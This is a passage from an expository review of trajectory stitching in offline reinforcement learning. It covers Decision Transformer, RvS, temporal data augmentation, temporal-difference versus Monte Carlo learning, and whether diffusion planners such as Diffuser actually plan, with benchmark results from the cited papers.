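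With unlimited data, this kind of imitation has a simple solution. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write it for returns, and it has the same form for goals:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β(a | s) is how often the recorded behavior takes action a in state s, and the fraction is the factor by which taking that action changed the probability of outcome g. This is Bayes' rule, which reweights the recorded action frequencies by the outcomes that followed. If g never followed s in any trajectory, the fraction is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A network still produces an output in that case, but the data don't determine it.

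### An early dispute

Chen and colleagues reported that Decision Transformer can stitch, or join segments of different training trajectories. Their example uses a graph of 20 nodes and 1,000 random walks of ten steps each. The reward is −1 for every step not at the goal node, so a higher return means a shorter path. The model predicts which returns are likely from the current node, and a program multiplies those probabilities by weights that strongly favor short paths, then samples a return. The resulting paths were close to the shortest possible. In 15.8% of cases, the path wasn't part of any training walk, so the model had joined segments of different walks.

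Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave a counterexample with three states and two steps in which imitation fails even with unlimited data. Some recorded trajectories start in s₀ with a random first action, and those that reach s₂ take the bad action there, so none earns any reward. Other trajectories start elsewhere and take the good action in s₂, which earns 1. The best plan from s₀ is to go to s₂ and take the good action. The data contain both halves of this plan, but no trajectory from s₀ ever earned 1, so the model's action in s₀ is undefined when it is conditioned on a return of 1. Conditioning on a return of 0 makes the model copy the random first action, which gives it at most a 50% chance of taking the best route. Decision Transformer can do even worse because it also conditions on its own history, and no recorded trajectory went from s₀ to s₂ and then took the good action.

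A neural network might still find the answer by extrapolating, so the researchers ran a test with a point that moves around a walled area. In the easier dataset, some trajectories led upward from the start and others led from the left side to the goal. RvS did almost as well as methods based on dynamic programming, such as temporal-difference learning. Decision Transformer failed completely because it kept following the recorded trajectories to the top of the area. When the researchers added trajectories that led right from the start, RvS failed too. It had succeeded earlier by copying the most common behavior at the start, which happened to lead to places where the data showed the way to the goal.

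### Three abilities called stitching

In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers use "stitching" for three different abilities. The first is preferring a good route that is rare in the data over worse routes that are common, which mainly affects how much data a method needs. The second is evaluating behavior that differs from the recorded behavior and repeatedly improving on it, which Q-learning can do. The third is finding a route between two states that never occur in the same trajectory. A held-out start-goal pair tests this third ability, which Ghugare and colleagues study as "combinatorial generalization".

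Their definition starts from several data collectors with different habits. Collector h takes action a in state s with probability β_h(a | s). Someone who pools the recordings and imitates them without regard to goals gets a blended walker:

β(a | s) = Σ_h β_h(a | s) · p(h | s)

The weight p(h | s) is the probability that a recorded visit to s belongs to collector h. By a classic theorem, the blended walker visits each state as often as the collectors do on average. It can still travel between different pairs of states. A collector keeps its habits for a whole trajectory, while the blended walker in effect draws a new collector at every step. Combinatorial generalization is the difference between a policy's average success on two sets of pairs:

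gap = average success on pairs (s, g) from the blended walker − average success on pairs (s, g) from single collectors

A policy with a gap near zero handles joined routes about as well as recorded ones. The gap is negative if the policy can only follow recorded routes.

Ghugare and colleagues use a graph of five states and two actions, up and right, to prove that the two sets can differ. One collector always starts in state 2 and goes up through state 3 to state 5. The other starts in state 1 and goes right through 3 to 4. They produce equal amounts of data, so the blended walker, after going up from 2 to 3, continues up half the time and right half the time. Half of its walks from 2 therefore end in 4. No recorded walk goes from 2 to 4, so the pair (2, 4) has zero probability in training however long the collectors keep recording, even though the data include both steps of the route.

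This explains how Chen and colleagues could see joined paths. A single random walker produced all their data, so the blended walker was the same as the one that collected the data. With enough walks, the recordings would contain every pair that a ten-step walk can connect. The 15.8% figure therefore rules out replay of whole stored paths, but it doesn't show success on a pair that the recorded behavior could never produce. Brandfonbrener and colleagues combined data from two processes that behaved differently, which can leave such pairs out of the recordings.

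The definition also has a weakness as a test because the collectors recorded many of the blended walker's pairs. A policy could therefore fail on every unseen pair and still have a modest gap. In their maze experiments, Ghugare and colleagues test only on pairs whose two states come from different collectors' regions.

### Success from ignoring the goal

In the five-state graph, an imitator can get from state 2 to state 4 by accident. Every recorded move from 2 goes up, so a network can fit those moves perfectly by always going up from 2. It then arrives in 3, where the training data show how to reach 4. But every recorded move with goal 4 goes right, so a network can fit those moves perfectly by always going right when the goal is 4. That network goes right immediately from 2 and fails.

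Ghugare and colleagues trained Decision Transformer ten times on a similar graph, changing only the random seed. Three models reached the held-out goal and seven didn't. At the start state, the successful models gave the same output for every goal. The failed models' outputs didn't depend on the state when the held-out goal was given. The researchers then changed the data so that the correct first action depended on the goal, and all ten models failed. On a graph of seven states, all ten succeeded at first and none did after the same change.

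A model can succeed on a strictly held-out start-goal pair with every random seed even if its first action doesn't depend on the goal. A tester can detect this with little effort by giving the model a different goal from the same start and checking whether the first action changes.

### Mazes whose test routes were already in the data

D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for reinforcement learning, includes mazes designed partly to test stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start-goal pairs in the test already occur in the training data. The recorded agent travels from one region to one of a few goal regions, and the test draws its starts and goals from similar regions. The agent's direction also depends largely on its location. In the top row of the U-shaped maze, for example, it always moves right, which allows the same shortcut as in the small graphs. An agent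 can therefore score high on these mazes without stitching. Ghugare and colleagues suggest that this may be why outcome-conditioned imitation had done so well on them.

Low scores are hard to interpret too. *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", in a medium-sized D4RL maze. Decision Transformer, conditioned on return, scores 0.8 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, while implicit Q-learning, a temporal-difference method, scores 78.5. Even if the data covers the test pairs, a request for a high return can fail because few recorded trajectories earned one.

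Ghugare and colleagues therefore recorded new data in the same mazes, which come in U-shaped, medium and large versions. Each collector stays in its own region and travels between random points there, so its direction no longer reveals the goal. Neighboring regions overlap only slightly. The test uses two to six start-goal pairs per maze, with the start and goal of each pair in different regions. The agent is either a ball moved by applied forces or the ant.

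*Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) reports that RvS moved the ball to 17% of the goals in the U-shaped maze, 1% in the medium one and 3% in the large one. Decision Transformer also did poorly. Lei and colleagues retested both models and found notably poor results in the U-shaped and large mazes. The few successes may come from shortcuts, as Ghugare and colleagues believe, or from the network's tendency to treat nearby goals alike.

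Decision Transformer hardly improved on average across the ball mazes when trained on 10 million recorded steps, ten times the original number. Adding layers made no difference. By definition, the collectors never produce a trajectory between their regions, so recording for longer doesn't add one.

### Putting the joined routes into training

What did help was temporal data augmentation, which creates new training examples by changing the goals of old ones. A program first sorts all the recorded states into clusters of neighbors, 20 for the U-shaped maze, 40 for the medium one and 80 for the large one. It then draws an ordinary example with state s, action a and goal g. Half the time, it replaces the goal as follows:

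1. It picks a random state w from the same cluster as g, often on another trajectory.
2. It picks a new goal from later in the trajectory that contains w.
3. It trains the model to output the old action a for the new goal.

In the five-state graph, an ordinary example might be "in state 2 with goal 3, go up". The other collector's walk also includes state 3 and continues to state 4. The program can therefore change the goal from 3 to 4, producing "in state 2 with goal 4, go up", which is a correct example of the missing pair.

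The gains in the ball mazes were large. The table shows two versions of the augmentation, which *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* lists as state and goal augmentation. They apparently differ in whether the program clusters full states or only positions.

| Maze | RvS alone | RvS, state augmentation | RvS, goal augmentation | Decision Transformer, state augmentation | Decision Transformer, goal augmentation |
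|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 17% | 97% | 76% | 65% | 54% |
| Medium | 1% | 55% | 21% | 55% | 62% |
| Large | 3% | 38% | 31% | 35% | 39% |

Augmentation also helped when the models received images, although the program then clustered states by a crude distance between images. RvS improved on all four image tasks and Decision Transformer on three. In one of these tasks, each collector had fetched only one of two keys, and the target return at test time was 2, which no trajectory had reached.

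The model trained on the pair 2 and 4, with the correct action attached, although no recorded trajectory contains both. A clustering program joined the two routes during training, and the network does no more computation at use than it did before. Success on such pairs is therefore not evidence that the model searches when it is used. An evaluator who checked only the recordings would report the pair as held out. To know whether a pair is new to a model, an evaluator has to check the examples used in training as well as the original recordings.

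One replacement joins only two trajectories. If a route passes through three regions, augmentation may never have paired a start in the first with a goal in the third. Ghugare and colleagues prove that allowing more switches between collectors never shrinks the set of reachable goals and can enlarge it. The limit of one switch might partly explain why augmented RvS succeeds 97% of the time in the smallest maze but only 38% in the largest, though long routes also give a policy more chances to make mistakes.

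A model can also learn false connections from augmentation. Augmentation relies on neighboring states being about equally easy to reach, which isn't true of two points on opposite sides of a wall. In the medium maze, Lei and colleagues found that an augmented Decision Transformer could reach the goal but often generated paths that crossed walls, which they blame on unsuitable goals chosen during augmentation. A search that checked each step against a correct map would reject those paths, so the errors are consistent with the model having learned its joins from examples.

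*State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* (2025) does something similar for diffusion models. It builds long training trajectories from recorded segments chosen to make progress and reach new areas. A separate diffusion model then regenerates the states around each join to make the motion plausible. Planners trained on the enlarged dataset do much better on tasks that require stitching. But the added trajectories already contain joined routes, so a planner's later success may owe a lot to its training data.

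### Does stitching need temporal-difference learning?

Temporal-difference learning can fill in a missing pair without making any new trajectories. Q-learning, as in the graph experiments, trains the value of a step toward its reward plus the best value available afterward, multiplied here by γ = 0.9. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. In the five-state graph, the collector that goes right steps from 3 to 4, so that step gets a value of 1 for goal 4. The collector that goes up steps from 2 to 3, and that step gets a value of 0.9 for goal 4, even though this collector never reached 4. Monte Carlo learning instead trains each estimate on what followed in the same trajectory, so its table entry for the pair (2, 4) would stay at zero.

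Ghugare and colleagues describe dynamic programming as considering every way of joining the trajectories and selecting the best. Q-learning makes this comparison during training and produces a cached plan, like the completed reachability table for graphs, although the description sounds like search.

Other methods recover part of the benefit without temporal differences. Lei and colleagues give an imitation model an extra input, the estimated probability that an action will eventually lead to the goal. When they use the model, they set this input to the highest probability that the data support. In the medium D4RL maze, a version adapted to returns scored 49.0, compared with 0.8 for Decision Transformer and 78.5 for implicit Q-learning. Its total over six ant mazes was 316.4, compared with 126.3 for Decision Transformer and 432.0 for implicit Q-learning.

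Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, question the usual picture of two trajectories that cross, because in tasks with many dimensions two trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state. They therefore distinguish exact stitching, where the two pieces share a state, from generalized stitching, where they don't and the network has to treat different states as similar. They tested both on a grid where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to target positions.

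The exact-stitching experiment used a 6 × 6 grid divided into quarters. In training, the agent moved boxes from one quarter to a neighboring one. In the test, it had to move them to the diagonal quarter, which it could do by way of a neighboring one. With one box, DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, was nearly perfect in both training and the test. Two Monte Carlo methods did much worse in the test than in training, even with one box, which fits the traditional view. But DQN got worse as the number of boxes grew, and with four boxes it never succeeded in the test. The agent would carry one box toward the diagonal quarter too soon, leaving the boxes spread out in a way that had never occurred in training.

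DQN's success with one box also depends on how it trains. Half of the goals that the researchers substitute into its training examples are random states. Training can therefore pair a state from one quarter with a goal from the diagonal quarter, even when that pair is new as a task, and the update can then carry value between them.

To test generalized stitching, the agent was trained on a 5 × 5 grid where some boxes were already on their targets, then tested on tasks where it had to move all of them. Monte Carlo methods did stitch in this setup. One of them, contrastive reinforcement learning, still performed well when it had to move four boxes after moving only three per task in training. When training required moving two boxes and the test required three, every method except a Monte Carlo version of DQN had a fairly small gap between training and test performance. The researchers think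 this version explored too little.

Enlarging the value network narrowed the gap for both kinds of method and had a bigger effect than switching between them. This seems to conflict with Ghugare and colleagues, who gained nothing from extra layers, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Decision Transformer imitated actions from a fixed set of recordings, whereas these agents learned values and collected 500 million steps of their own. The test of network size also used the task with some boxes already in place, where the agent can solve the whole problem without leaving the states it knows from training. Temporal-difference learning is evidently not required for all forms of stitching, but these results don't show that a larger network alone would close the gap between separate maze regions.

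### Making distant goals resemble nearer ones

If Monte Carlo methods can stitch, the joining may happen in the network's representation of states. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea by giving an imitator a second task during training. The network must use the action and its representation of the current state to predict the representation of the state k steps later. The value of k is random, and each value is γ times as likely as the one before it. The successor representation weights future states the same way, and under some simplifying assumptions the learned representations approximate it.

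This gives states that often follow one another similar representations. In the five-state graph, the representation of goal 4 would resemble that of state 3. A policy in state 2 with goal 4 would then go up, much as it does for the familiar pair of state 2 and goal 3.

The tests come from OGBench, a collection of goal-reaching tasks. In the mazes, each training trajectory spans at most four cells, but the test routes are longer. The table gives average success over eight tasks, seven of which involve moving around an arena or maze. It also gives success for the ant in the large maze.

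| Training of the imitator | Average success, eight tasks | Ant in the large maze |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26% | 3% |
| With contrastive learning, a Monte Carlo method | 27% | 11% |
| With a temporal-difference version of the successor representation | 32% | 23% |
| With self-prediction | 35% | 19% |

Self-prediction did best on average, but the temporal-difference version did better in both ant mazes that used coordinates rather than images. In a separate comparison on seven of the tasks, predicting only the next state, rather than states further ahead, cut the average from 33% to 24%. Lawson and colleagues also compared distances between representations with the shortest paths through the mazes. Methods whose distances matched the paths more closely succeeded more often.

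This supports an explanation based on stored closeness, like the one for transformers that memorized graphs with many arms. The policy's feed-forward network turns representations of the current state and the goal into an action without laying out a route. In a still larger maze, self-prediction's score declined most slowly as the goals moved farther away, but every method scored zero on the most distant goals, some of which require joining about eight trajectories. Discounted closeness shrinks by a factor of γ with each step, so for distant goals even a small error can hide which neighboring cell is closer to the goal.

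## Diffuser and the claim that sampling can be planning

The imitators in the maze experiments choose one action at a time, whereas Diffuser generates a whole trajectory at once. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) argued that generating a trajectory is already a way of planning. Researchers usually train a network to predict what each action will do, then let a conventional optimizer use those predictions to look for a good sequence of actions. Janner and colleagues noted that this often fails because the optimizer finds sequences that exploit the network's mistakes. They instead moved as much of the optimizer's work as they could into a generative model, so that sampling from the model and planning with it would be "nearly identical".

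### An array with a column for every time step

Diffuser represents a trajectory as a two-dimensional array. Each column is a time step, with the state s above the action a:

| Step 0 | Step 1 | … | Step T |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | s₁ | … | s_T |
| a₀ | a₁ | … | a_T |

In the mazes, each state is four numbers (position and velocity in two dimensions) and each action is two (acceleration). A plan for the largest maze has 384 columns of six numbers, or 2,304 in all. In a conference talk, Janner and colleagues compared such an array to a single-channel image, and Diffuser denoises it much as an image model denoises a picture.

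The network denoises all the columns together. A model that writes a plan from left to right has to choose the first step before it generates the later ones, even though the right first step depends on where the plan has to end. Most of the network consists of temporal convolutions, which compute new values for each column from a few nearby columns before and after it, using the same weights at every position.

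Training uses recorded trajectories and, in the paper's account, no task. It produces a distribution p(τ) over plausible trajectories. The task comes in at use, as a function h(τ) that says how well a trajectory fits it, and the program then tries to sample from

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) · h(τ)

For rewards, h(τ) is e raised to the total reward. Suppose a direct route has a probability of 9% under p and a detour has 1%, but the direct route earns 3 points less because it crosses a wet floor. Multiplying by h raises the detour's weight relative to the direct route's by a factor of e³, or about 20. Between these two, the sampler would choose the detour about 69% of the time. An optimizer would always choose it, so even perfect sampling from this product doesn't guarantee the best plan.

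Sampling from the product exactly is intractable, so Diffuser approximates it with guidance. A second network, J, learns to predict the total reward of a partly noisy trajectory. If μ is the slightly cleaner array that the denoiser proposes, the program shifts it to

μ + αΣ∇J(μ)

and then adds a little fresh noise. The gradient ∇J points toward higher predicted reward, Σ is the covariance of the noise at that step, and α sets the strength of the push. The program executes only the first action of the finished plan and then replans from the new state. This is slow, so Janner and colleagues also tried adding a moderate amount of noise to the previous plan and denoising it again. On a simulated walking robot, this worked nearly as well with a tenth of the usual denoising steps.

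### One sample, from noise to route

For a goal, h(τ) is zero for every trajectory that doesn't have the required states in the required columns. The gradient of such a function is useless, so Diffuser uses inpainting instead. In the U-shaped maze, where a plan has 128 columns, a sample proceeds as follows:

1. A program fills the 6 × 128 array with random numbers.
2. It writes the start state into the first column and the goal state into the last.
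3. The program runs one denoising step on the whole array.
4. This step also changed the two endpoints, so the program writes them back in.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until no noise remains.
6. A controller steers the agent along the planned positions, without replanning on the way.

Every plan made this way ends at the goal because the program put the goal there, so only the columns in between show whether the model found a route.

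Overwriting the endpoints also only approximates sampling from p(τ | start, goal). *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso et al., 2024) repeats an earlier criticism from research on video models that this kind of replacement is mathematically unprincipled and can produce inconsistent sequences. For example, the model may fill in a middle that doesn't quite fit the ends.

### How local corrections could add up to a route

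Janner and colleagues attribute Diffuser's success to its many small corrections. If the network sees only nearby columns, one denoising step can at most make each column fit its neighbors. But over many steps, the effect of a fixed start and goal spreads along the array until the whole plan is coherent.

A much simpler procedure works the same way. Take five points on a line, fix the first at 0 and the last at 8, and set the three between them to 0. On every pass, replace each of the three with the average of its two neighbors:

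| After pass | Second point | Third point | Fourth point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Many more | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The goal affects the fourth point on the first pass, the third point on the second pass, and the second point on the third pass. The points end up evenly spaced from start to goal, although each calculation used no more than two neighbors and none compared complete paths. Diffuser replaces the averaging with a network that has learned which short stretches resemble the recordings. Recorded agents don't walk through walls, so stretches that cross a wall don't match what the network learned.

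The averaging has only one possible result, but a maze may offer two ways around a block. Early in denoising, the half of the plan near the start could head around one side while the half near the goal heads around the other. Small corrections then have to move one half to the other side, and they might instead leave a path that cuts through the block. Janner and colleagues claim only that local consistency can produce global coherence, and whether it does in a given maze is an empirical question.

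### The maze scores

The main numerical test used three D4RL mazes, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for every time step it spends close to the goal. A score of 100 matches a reference expert. Janner and colleagues compared Diffuser with two temporal-difference methods, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, and with MPPI, a search method that simulates many candidate action sequences and favors those that earn more reward. In this test, MPPI used the maze's true dynamics.

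| Test | MPPI | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning | Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, U-shaped maze | 33.2 | 5.7 | 47.4 | 113.9 |
| One goal, medium maze | 10.2 | 5.0 | 34.9 | 121.5 |
| One goal, large maze | 5.1 | 12.5 | 58.6 | 123.0 |
| Changing goals, U-shaped maze | 41.2 | – | 24.8 | 128.9 |
| Changing goals, medium maze | 15.4 | – | 12.1 | 127.2 |
| Changing goals, large maze | 8.0 | – | 13.9 | 132.1 |

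In the standard version of the test, the goal is always the same place. Janner and colleagues added a version that draws a new goal at the start of every episode. They didn't retrain Diffuser for it and changed only the state written into the last column. Diffuser's average score rose from 119.5 to 129.4. Implicit Q-learning's fell from 47.0 to 16.9, even though they retrained it with goals taken from later in the same trajectories. So one trained Diffuser can be used for many goals, which is an advantage over a method that learns values for a single goal.

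It shows much less about new routes. D4RL marked the junctions and turns of each maze as waypoints and recorded an agent traveling between them at random. No recorded trip aimed at the test's goal in particular, so the goal was new as an instruction, but the agent had probably passed through that part of the maze many times. This fits Ghugare and colleagues' finding that a high score on these mazes doesn't require stitching.

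The score also rewards staying at the goal, so an agent that reaches it quickly and wanders off scores lower than one that arrives late and stays. According to *Diffusion Forcing*, the recordings contain no example of an agent staying at the goal, so a model that imitates them should tend to leave. Diffuser may have scored higher because its slow plans kept the agent near the goal for longer. A score of 132 therefore doesn't mean that Diffuser found better routes than the expert. The time until the agent first reaches the goal would be a fairer measure.

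The controller also accounts for some of Diffuser's success in the mazes. Diffuser generates actions along with states, but its maze code discards the actions and uses a hand-written rule to steer toward the planned positions. *Diffusion Forcing* reports that performance dropped dramatically when the generated actions were executed directly. This objection is weaker than the one about coverage, because the planned positions still came from the model. But inpainting fixes the last planned position at the goal, so a controller that steers toward that position may reach the goal even if the rest of the plan is poor. *Diffusion ReRoll* (2026), which still uses Diffuser as a baseline and borrows its controller, guards against this by limiting the time allowed and, once the plan runs out, having the controller aim for the second-to-last planned point instead of the goal.

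MPPI's results are an even better reason not to treat the score as a measure of planning. It searched with a perfect model of the maze and averaged 16.2 on the fixed goals. Random action sequences rarely come near a goal hundreds of steps away, so MPPI had few useful alternatives to compare. A method that draws a single sample can score 120, so we can't tell from the score whether a method searched.

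### Straight lines in training, a V at the test

A much smaller demonstration is better evidence that Diffuser can produce something new. Janner and colleagues trained it only on straight trajectories that cross each other. They then fixed the start on one line and the goal on another. Diffuser produced a V-shaped route that followed the first line to the crossing and then the second line to the goal.

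The training data contained both halves of the V and the point where they meet, but not the complete route or that pairing of start and goal. This rules out replay of a whole trajectory. A stored table indexed by goal is also unlikely, because the training described in the paper sets no goals and has no temporal-difference updates to carry information from one half to the other. The remaining explanation is local recombination, which Janner and colleagues also propose. They attribute the joins to the temporal convolutions.

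The demonstration is stronger evidence than the maze scores because the experimenters controlled what the data contained. A single good V on the crossed lines is enough to show that the model joined two trajectories, whereas a maze score of 123 doesn't show how many of the routes were new. However, the demonstration is just a figure, with no success rate or baseline. *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (O'Mahoney, Yu and Havoutis, 2025) later reported the same kind of join on crossed lines, so the original result was probably not a fluke. It used a close relative of a diffusion model, with the same type of network and the same inpainting.

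The V is very weak evidence of search, though. The lines meet in only one place, so a route that fits together locally has to turn there. Every recorded trajectory from the start also heads for the crossing, so the first half of the route would be right for any of the other endpoints. This resembles the small graphs on which imitators reached a held-out goal while ignoring it at the first step. A harder version would have several crossings and put the most inviting one on a line that leads away from the goal.

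*Diffusion Forcing* describes a different diffusion model, trained on crossed lines, in which the joining could be switched on and off without retraining. When the model kept its memory of earlier states, it reproduced the straight lines. When it made short plans without that memory, it produced V shapes. Removing memory is unlikely to make a model better at planning, so the joins more likely happen because the first half of a route doesn't constrain the second.

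### Towers in an order set at test time

To test a richer kind of goal, Janner and colleagues used a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks. They trained one model on 10,000 demonstrations and tested it on three tasks. In the first, the arm builds the tallest tower it can, and the model samples without guidance. In the second, it has to stack the blocks in a given order. In the third, it has to match a new arrangement of reference blocks. A score of 100 means a perfectly executed stack.

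| Task | BCQ | Conservative Q-learning | Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallest tower | 0.0 | 24.4 | 58.7 |
| Given order | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| New arrangement | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.9 |

BCQ is another method that learns from recorded data, and both baselines received goals as inputs for the second and third tasks. Their scores of zero make them weak baselines, so it is more useful to compare Diffuser's scores across tasks. Adding a goal at test time lowered Diffuser's score by 13 points in one task and did not lower it in the other. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the stacking itself, which also failed often without a particular goal.

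What was new here was the goal, and probably many of the states along the way, since an arm that is partway through an unfamiliar stack faces configurations that the demonstrations lack. The individual skills weren't new. To steer the sampler toward "block A on block B", the researchers trained a classifier on the demonstrations to recognize that state. They combined it with a term that pushes for contact between the arm and block A during roughly the first half of a plan:

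h_contact(τ) = −Σ (c_i − 1)², summed over about the first 64 time steps

Here c_i is the entry in the array that records contact with A, and it equals 1 when the arm touches the block.

These functions supply a good part of the plan. They specify which block to pick up and that the arm should touch it early, and they describe a single placement rather than a whole tower. Something outside the sampler apparently divided the tower into placements and put them in order. Diffuser still had to produce 128 coordinated steps of arm movement, which is hard, but someone who hears that it "planned a tower" might think it worked out the order.

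The demonstrations came from PDDLStream, a conventional planner that combines symbolic reasoning with sampled arm motions. So search happened before training, and the network learned from its results. The path-finding transformers also learned from paths that another program produced.

### Longer and shorter plans

A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so it works on an array of any width. Diffuser's users can therefore set the length of a plan after training by choosing how many columns of noise to start from. Janner and colleagues show plans of different lengths from a single model. They also report that shorter plans worked in many of their tasks if they weakened the guidance. For one simulated running robot, they cut the plan from 32 steps to 4.

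In this case the plan's length is new, but the short stretches that make it up can all be familiar. A network that accepts a wider array may still fill it with a poor plan. *Extendable Planning via Multiscale Diffusion*, by Chen, Hamed and colleagues, describes planners like Diffuser as limited by the lengths of the trajectories in their training data.

The user also has to know roughly how long the route should be, because inpainting needs a length before it starts. If there are too few columns, no valid route fits between the start and the goal, but the program still writes the goal into the last column. If there are too many, the plan has to use up the extra time somehow. A breadth-first search doesn't need a length in advance, because it explores all routes of one step, then two and so on, and so finds the length of the shortest route as it runs.

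### Is drawing one sample enough to count as planning?

The best argument for calling this planning is that Diffuser is given its goal only after training. The path-finding transformers needed training on each target, whereas Diffuser, by the paper's account, learns what trajectories look like but nothing about which goals it will face. It then has to compute a route to each new goal, and every part of that route can depend on where it ends. The same weights served all the maze goals and all three stacking tasks. Janner and colleagues describe Diffuser as a prior over possible behaviors that a user can direct toward new tasks.

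Engineers also use "planning" for methods that never compare complete alternative plans. A standard trajectory optimizer starts with one rough path and repeatedly adjusts it to improve its score, and few people would deny that it plans. Diffuser with guidance does something similar, but also uses a trained model to make the motion more realistic.

Janner and colleagues also used Diffuser inside MPPI as the model that predicts the effects of actions, and the combination did no better than random on simulated walking and running robots. With its own sampling procedure, Diffuser averaged 77.5 on the same tasks, about level with implicit Q-learning at 77.0. They conclude that Diffuser's strength comes from combining modeling and planning, not from accurate prediction. The MPPI result could also mean that Diffuser's actions and states don't match each other well, as *Diffusion Forcing* found in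 the mazes. That would make Diffuser a poor simulator for another search method, but it wouldn't show that its own sampling is a form of search.

The objection to calling this planning applies to any plain denoiser. For each decision, the program turns one array of noise into one plan. It doesn't compare that plan with any other, and it has no step at which it could reject a route through a wall. If two routes lead to the goal, the random numbers largely determine which one it produces, so it can produce the longer one. Guidance uses a score, but only the score's slope at the current array, so it can improve a plan gradually but can't detect that a very different plan would be better. Inpainting, which produced all the goal-reaching results in the mazes, uses no score.

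A test with a locked door could distinguish the two views. Diffuser's learned distribution would still favor routes through the door, because those routes were common in the recordings. A user could add a penalty for touching the door without retraining the model, which was impossible for the successor representation's walker. The gradient of that penalty would push the path away from the doorway and into the wall beside it. If the only other route ran through the opposite side of the maze, every small change in that direction would at first make the path score worse, and a method that compares complete routes would have a clear advantage. None of the 2022 tests includes a case like this.

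Whether Diffuser plans therefore depends on what one means by planning. It computes a trajectory to fit a goal that it receives only at use, which is more than retrieving a stored answer. But it doesn't search, and one would expect the 2022 results from a conditional sampler that is good at local recombination. Later tests qualified the description of Diffuser as good at local recombination. In *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?*, Clark and Shkurti (2025) found that Diffuser's network takes in the whole trajectory rather than a small neighborhood, and that Diffuser completed none of the held-out start-goal pairs in their maze.

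## Which network designs reach unseen start-goal pairs

Diffuser's network completed none of the held-out start-goal pairs, while another network in the same experiment succeeded on 83.8% of its attempts. Clark and Shkurti trained both networks on the same recordings, tested them on the same pairs, and used the same inpainting to fix the starts and goals, so the difference came from the design of the network. The second network's success is evidence of planning if its design makes it better at searching, but not if the design only makes it better at joining familiar pieces.

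Two properties of a denoising network matter here. A network has a local receptive field if its output for each time step depends only on nearby steps. Write M[τ](k) for the output at step k when the input is a noisy trajectory τ, and Ω(k) for a window of steps around k. Locality means that

M[τ](k) = M[τ inside Ω(k)](k)

A network is shift equivariant if moving the input earlier or later in time moves the output by the same amount and changes nothing else. If U is such a shift, then

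M[U[τ]] = U[M[τ]]

A shift-equivariant network for a robot arm would denoise the motion of picking up a block the same way whether it comes at the start or the end of a plan.

### Counting copied routes

Clark and Shkurti describe each trajectory by the set of landmarks it visits. A generated trajectory counts as memorized if a single training trajectory contains all of its landmarks, and as novel otherwise. It is complete if it has at least as many landmarks as every training trajectory, and partial if it has fewer.

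A small maze shows how the test works. Its nine crossings form a three-by-three grid, with A, B and C in the top row, D, E and F in the middle, and G, H and I at the bottom. Walkers start at A, move only right or down, and finish at I. The training data has two routes, A-B-E-H-I and A-D-E-F-I.

| Generated route | One recording has all its landmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, E, H, I | Yes | Memorized, complete |
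| A, B, E, then a collision | Yes | Memorized, partial |
| A, B, E, F, I | No | Novel, complete |
| A, D, E, H, I | No | Novel, complete |
| A, B, C, F, I | No | Novel, complete |

The first novel route follows one recording to E and then the other. The last route would be harder to explain, because no recording visits C. A model that only joins recorded pieces can produce four of the six possible routes through this maze.

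The experiments used six environments, all designed so that new results require joining parts of different recordings:

| Environment | Task | Recordings | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | A point crosses an 11 × 11 grid of obstacles from corner to corner | 316 | About 705,000 |
| Lights | A simulated arm switches on buttons on a 4 × 4 board | 1,000 | 65,536 |
| Well-Plate, simulated | An arm moves three blocks from one 3 × 3 plate to another | 50 | 7,056 |
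| Well-Plate, real | The same task with a physical arm | 50 | 7,056 |
| Block-Stack | A simulated arm stacks six colored cubes | 100 | 720 |
| Didactic | A physical arm carries a cube between two areas | 3 | 1 |

In the maze, the landmarks are crossings. In Block-Stack, each landmark is a cube's color and its height in the stack. In Well-Plate, the landmarks are the cells the arm emptied and filled, so moving the same blocks in a new order doesn't count as novel.

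The two standard designs for diffusion planners mostly copied. They are the U-Net that Janner and colleagues used in Diffuser and the diffusion transformer (DiT), in which attention connects every time step with every other. In the corner-to-corner maze, none of the U-Net's completed routes were novel, and only about 2% of the DiT's were. Both networks finished the maze almost every time, so their completion rates did not reveal the copying.

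Clark and Shkurti built a third network, Eq-Net, to have both properties. It is a stack of convolutions with small kernels, so each convolution combines only a few neighboring positions. In the maze, it finished about 99% of the time, and about 80% of its completed routes were novel. It also produced more novel results than the U-Net and the DiT in the other four environments where the researchers measured novelty.

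Eq-Net still repeated one of the 316 recorded routes in its training data about 20% of the time, whereas a walker that flipped a coin at every crossing would do so less than 1% of the time. Smaller kernels reduced this repetition. In one set of runs, 51% of routes were novel with the largest kernels and 97% with the smallest. The smaller kernels also lowered completion slightly, from 99.1% to 96.5%.

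Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how much noise the sampler adds, barely changed each network's share of novel routes. At the highest temperature tested, the U-Net and the DiT never finished the maze.

### Why the usual network isn't local

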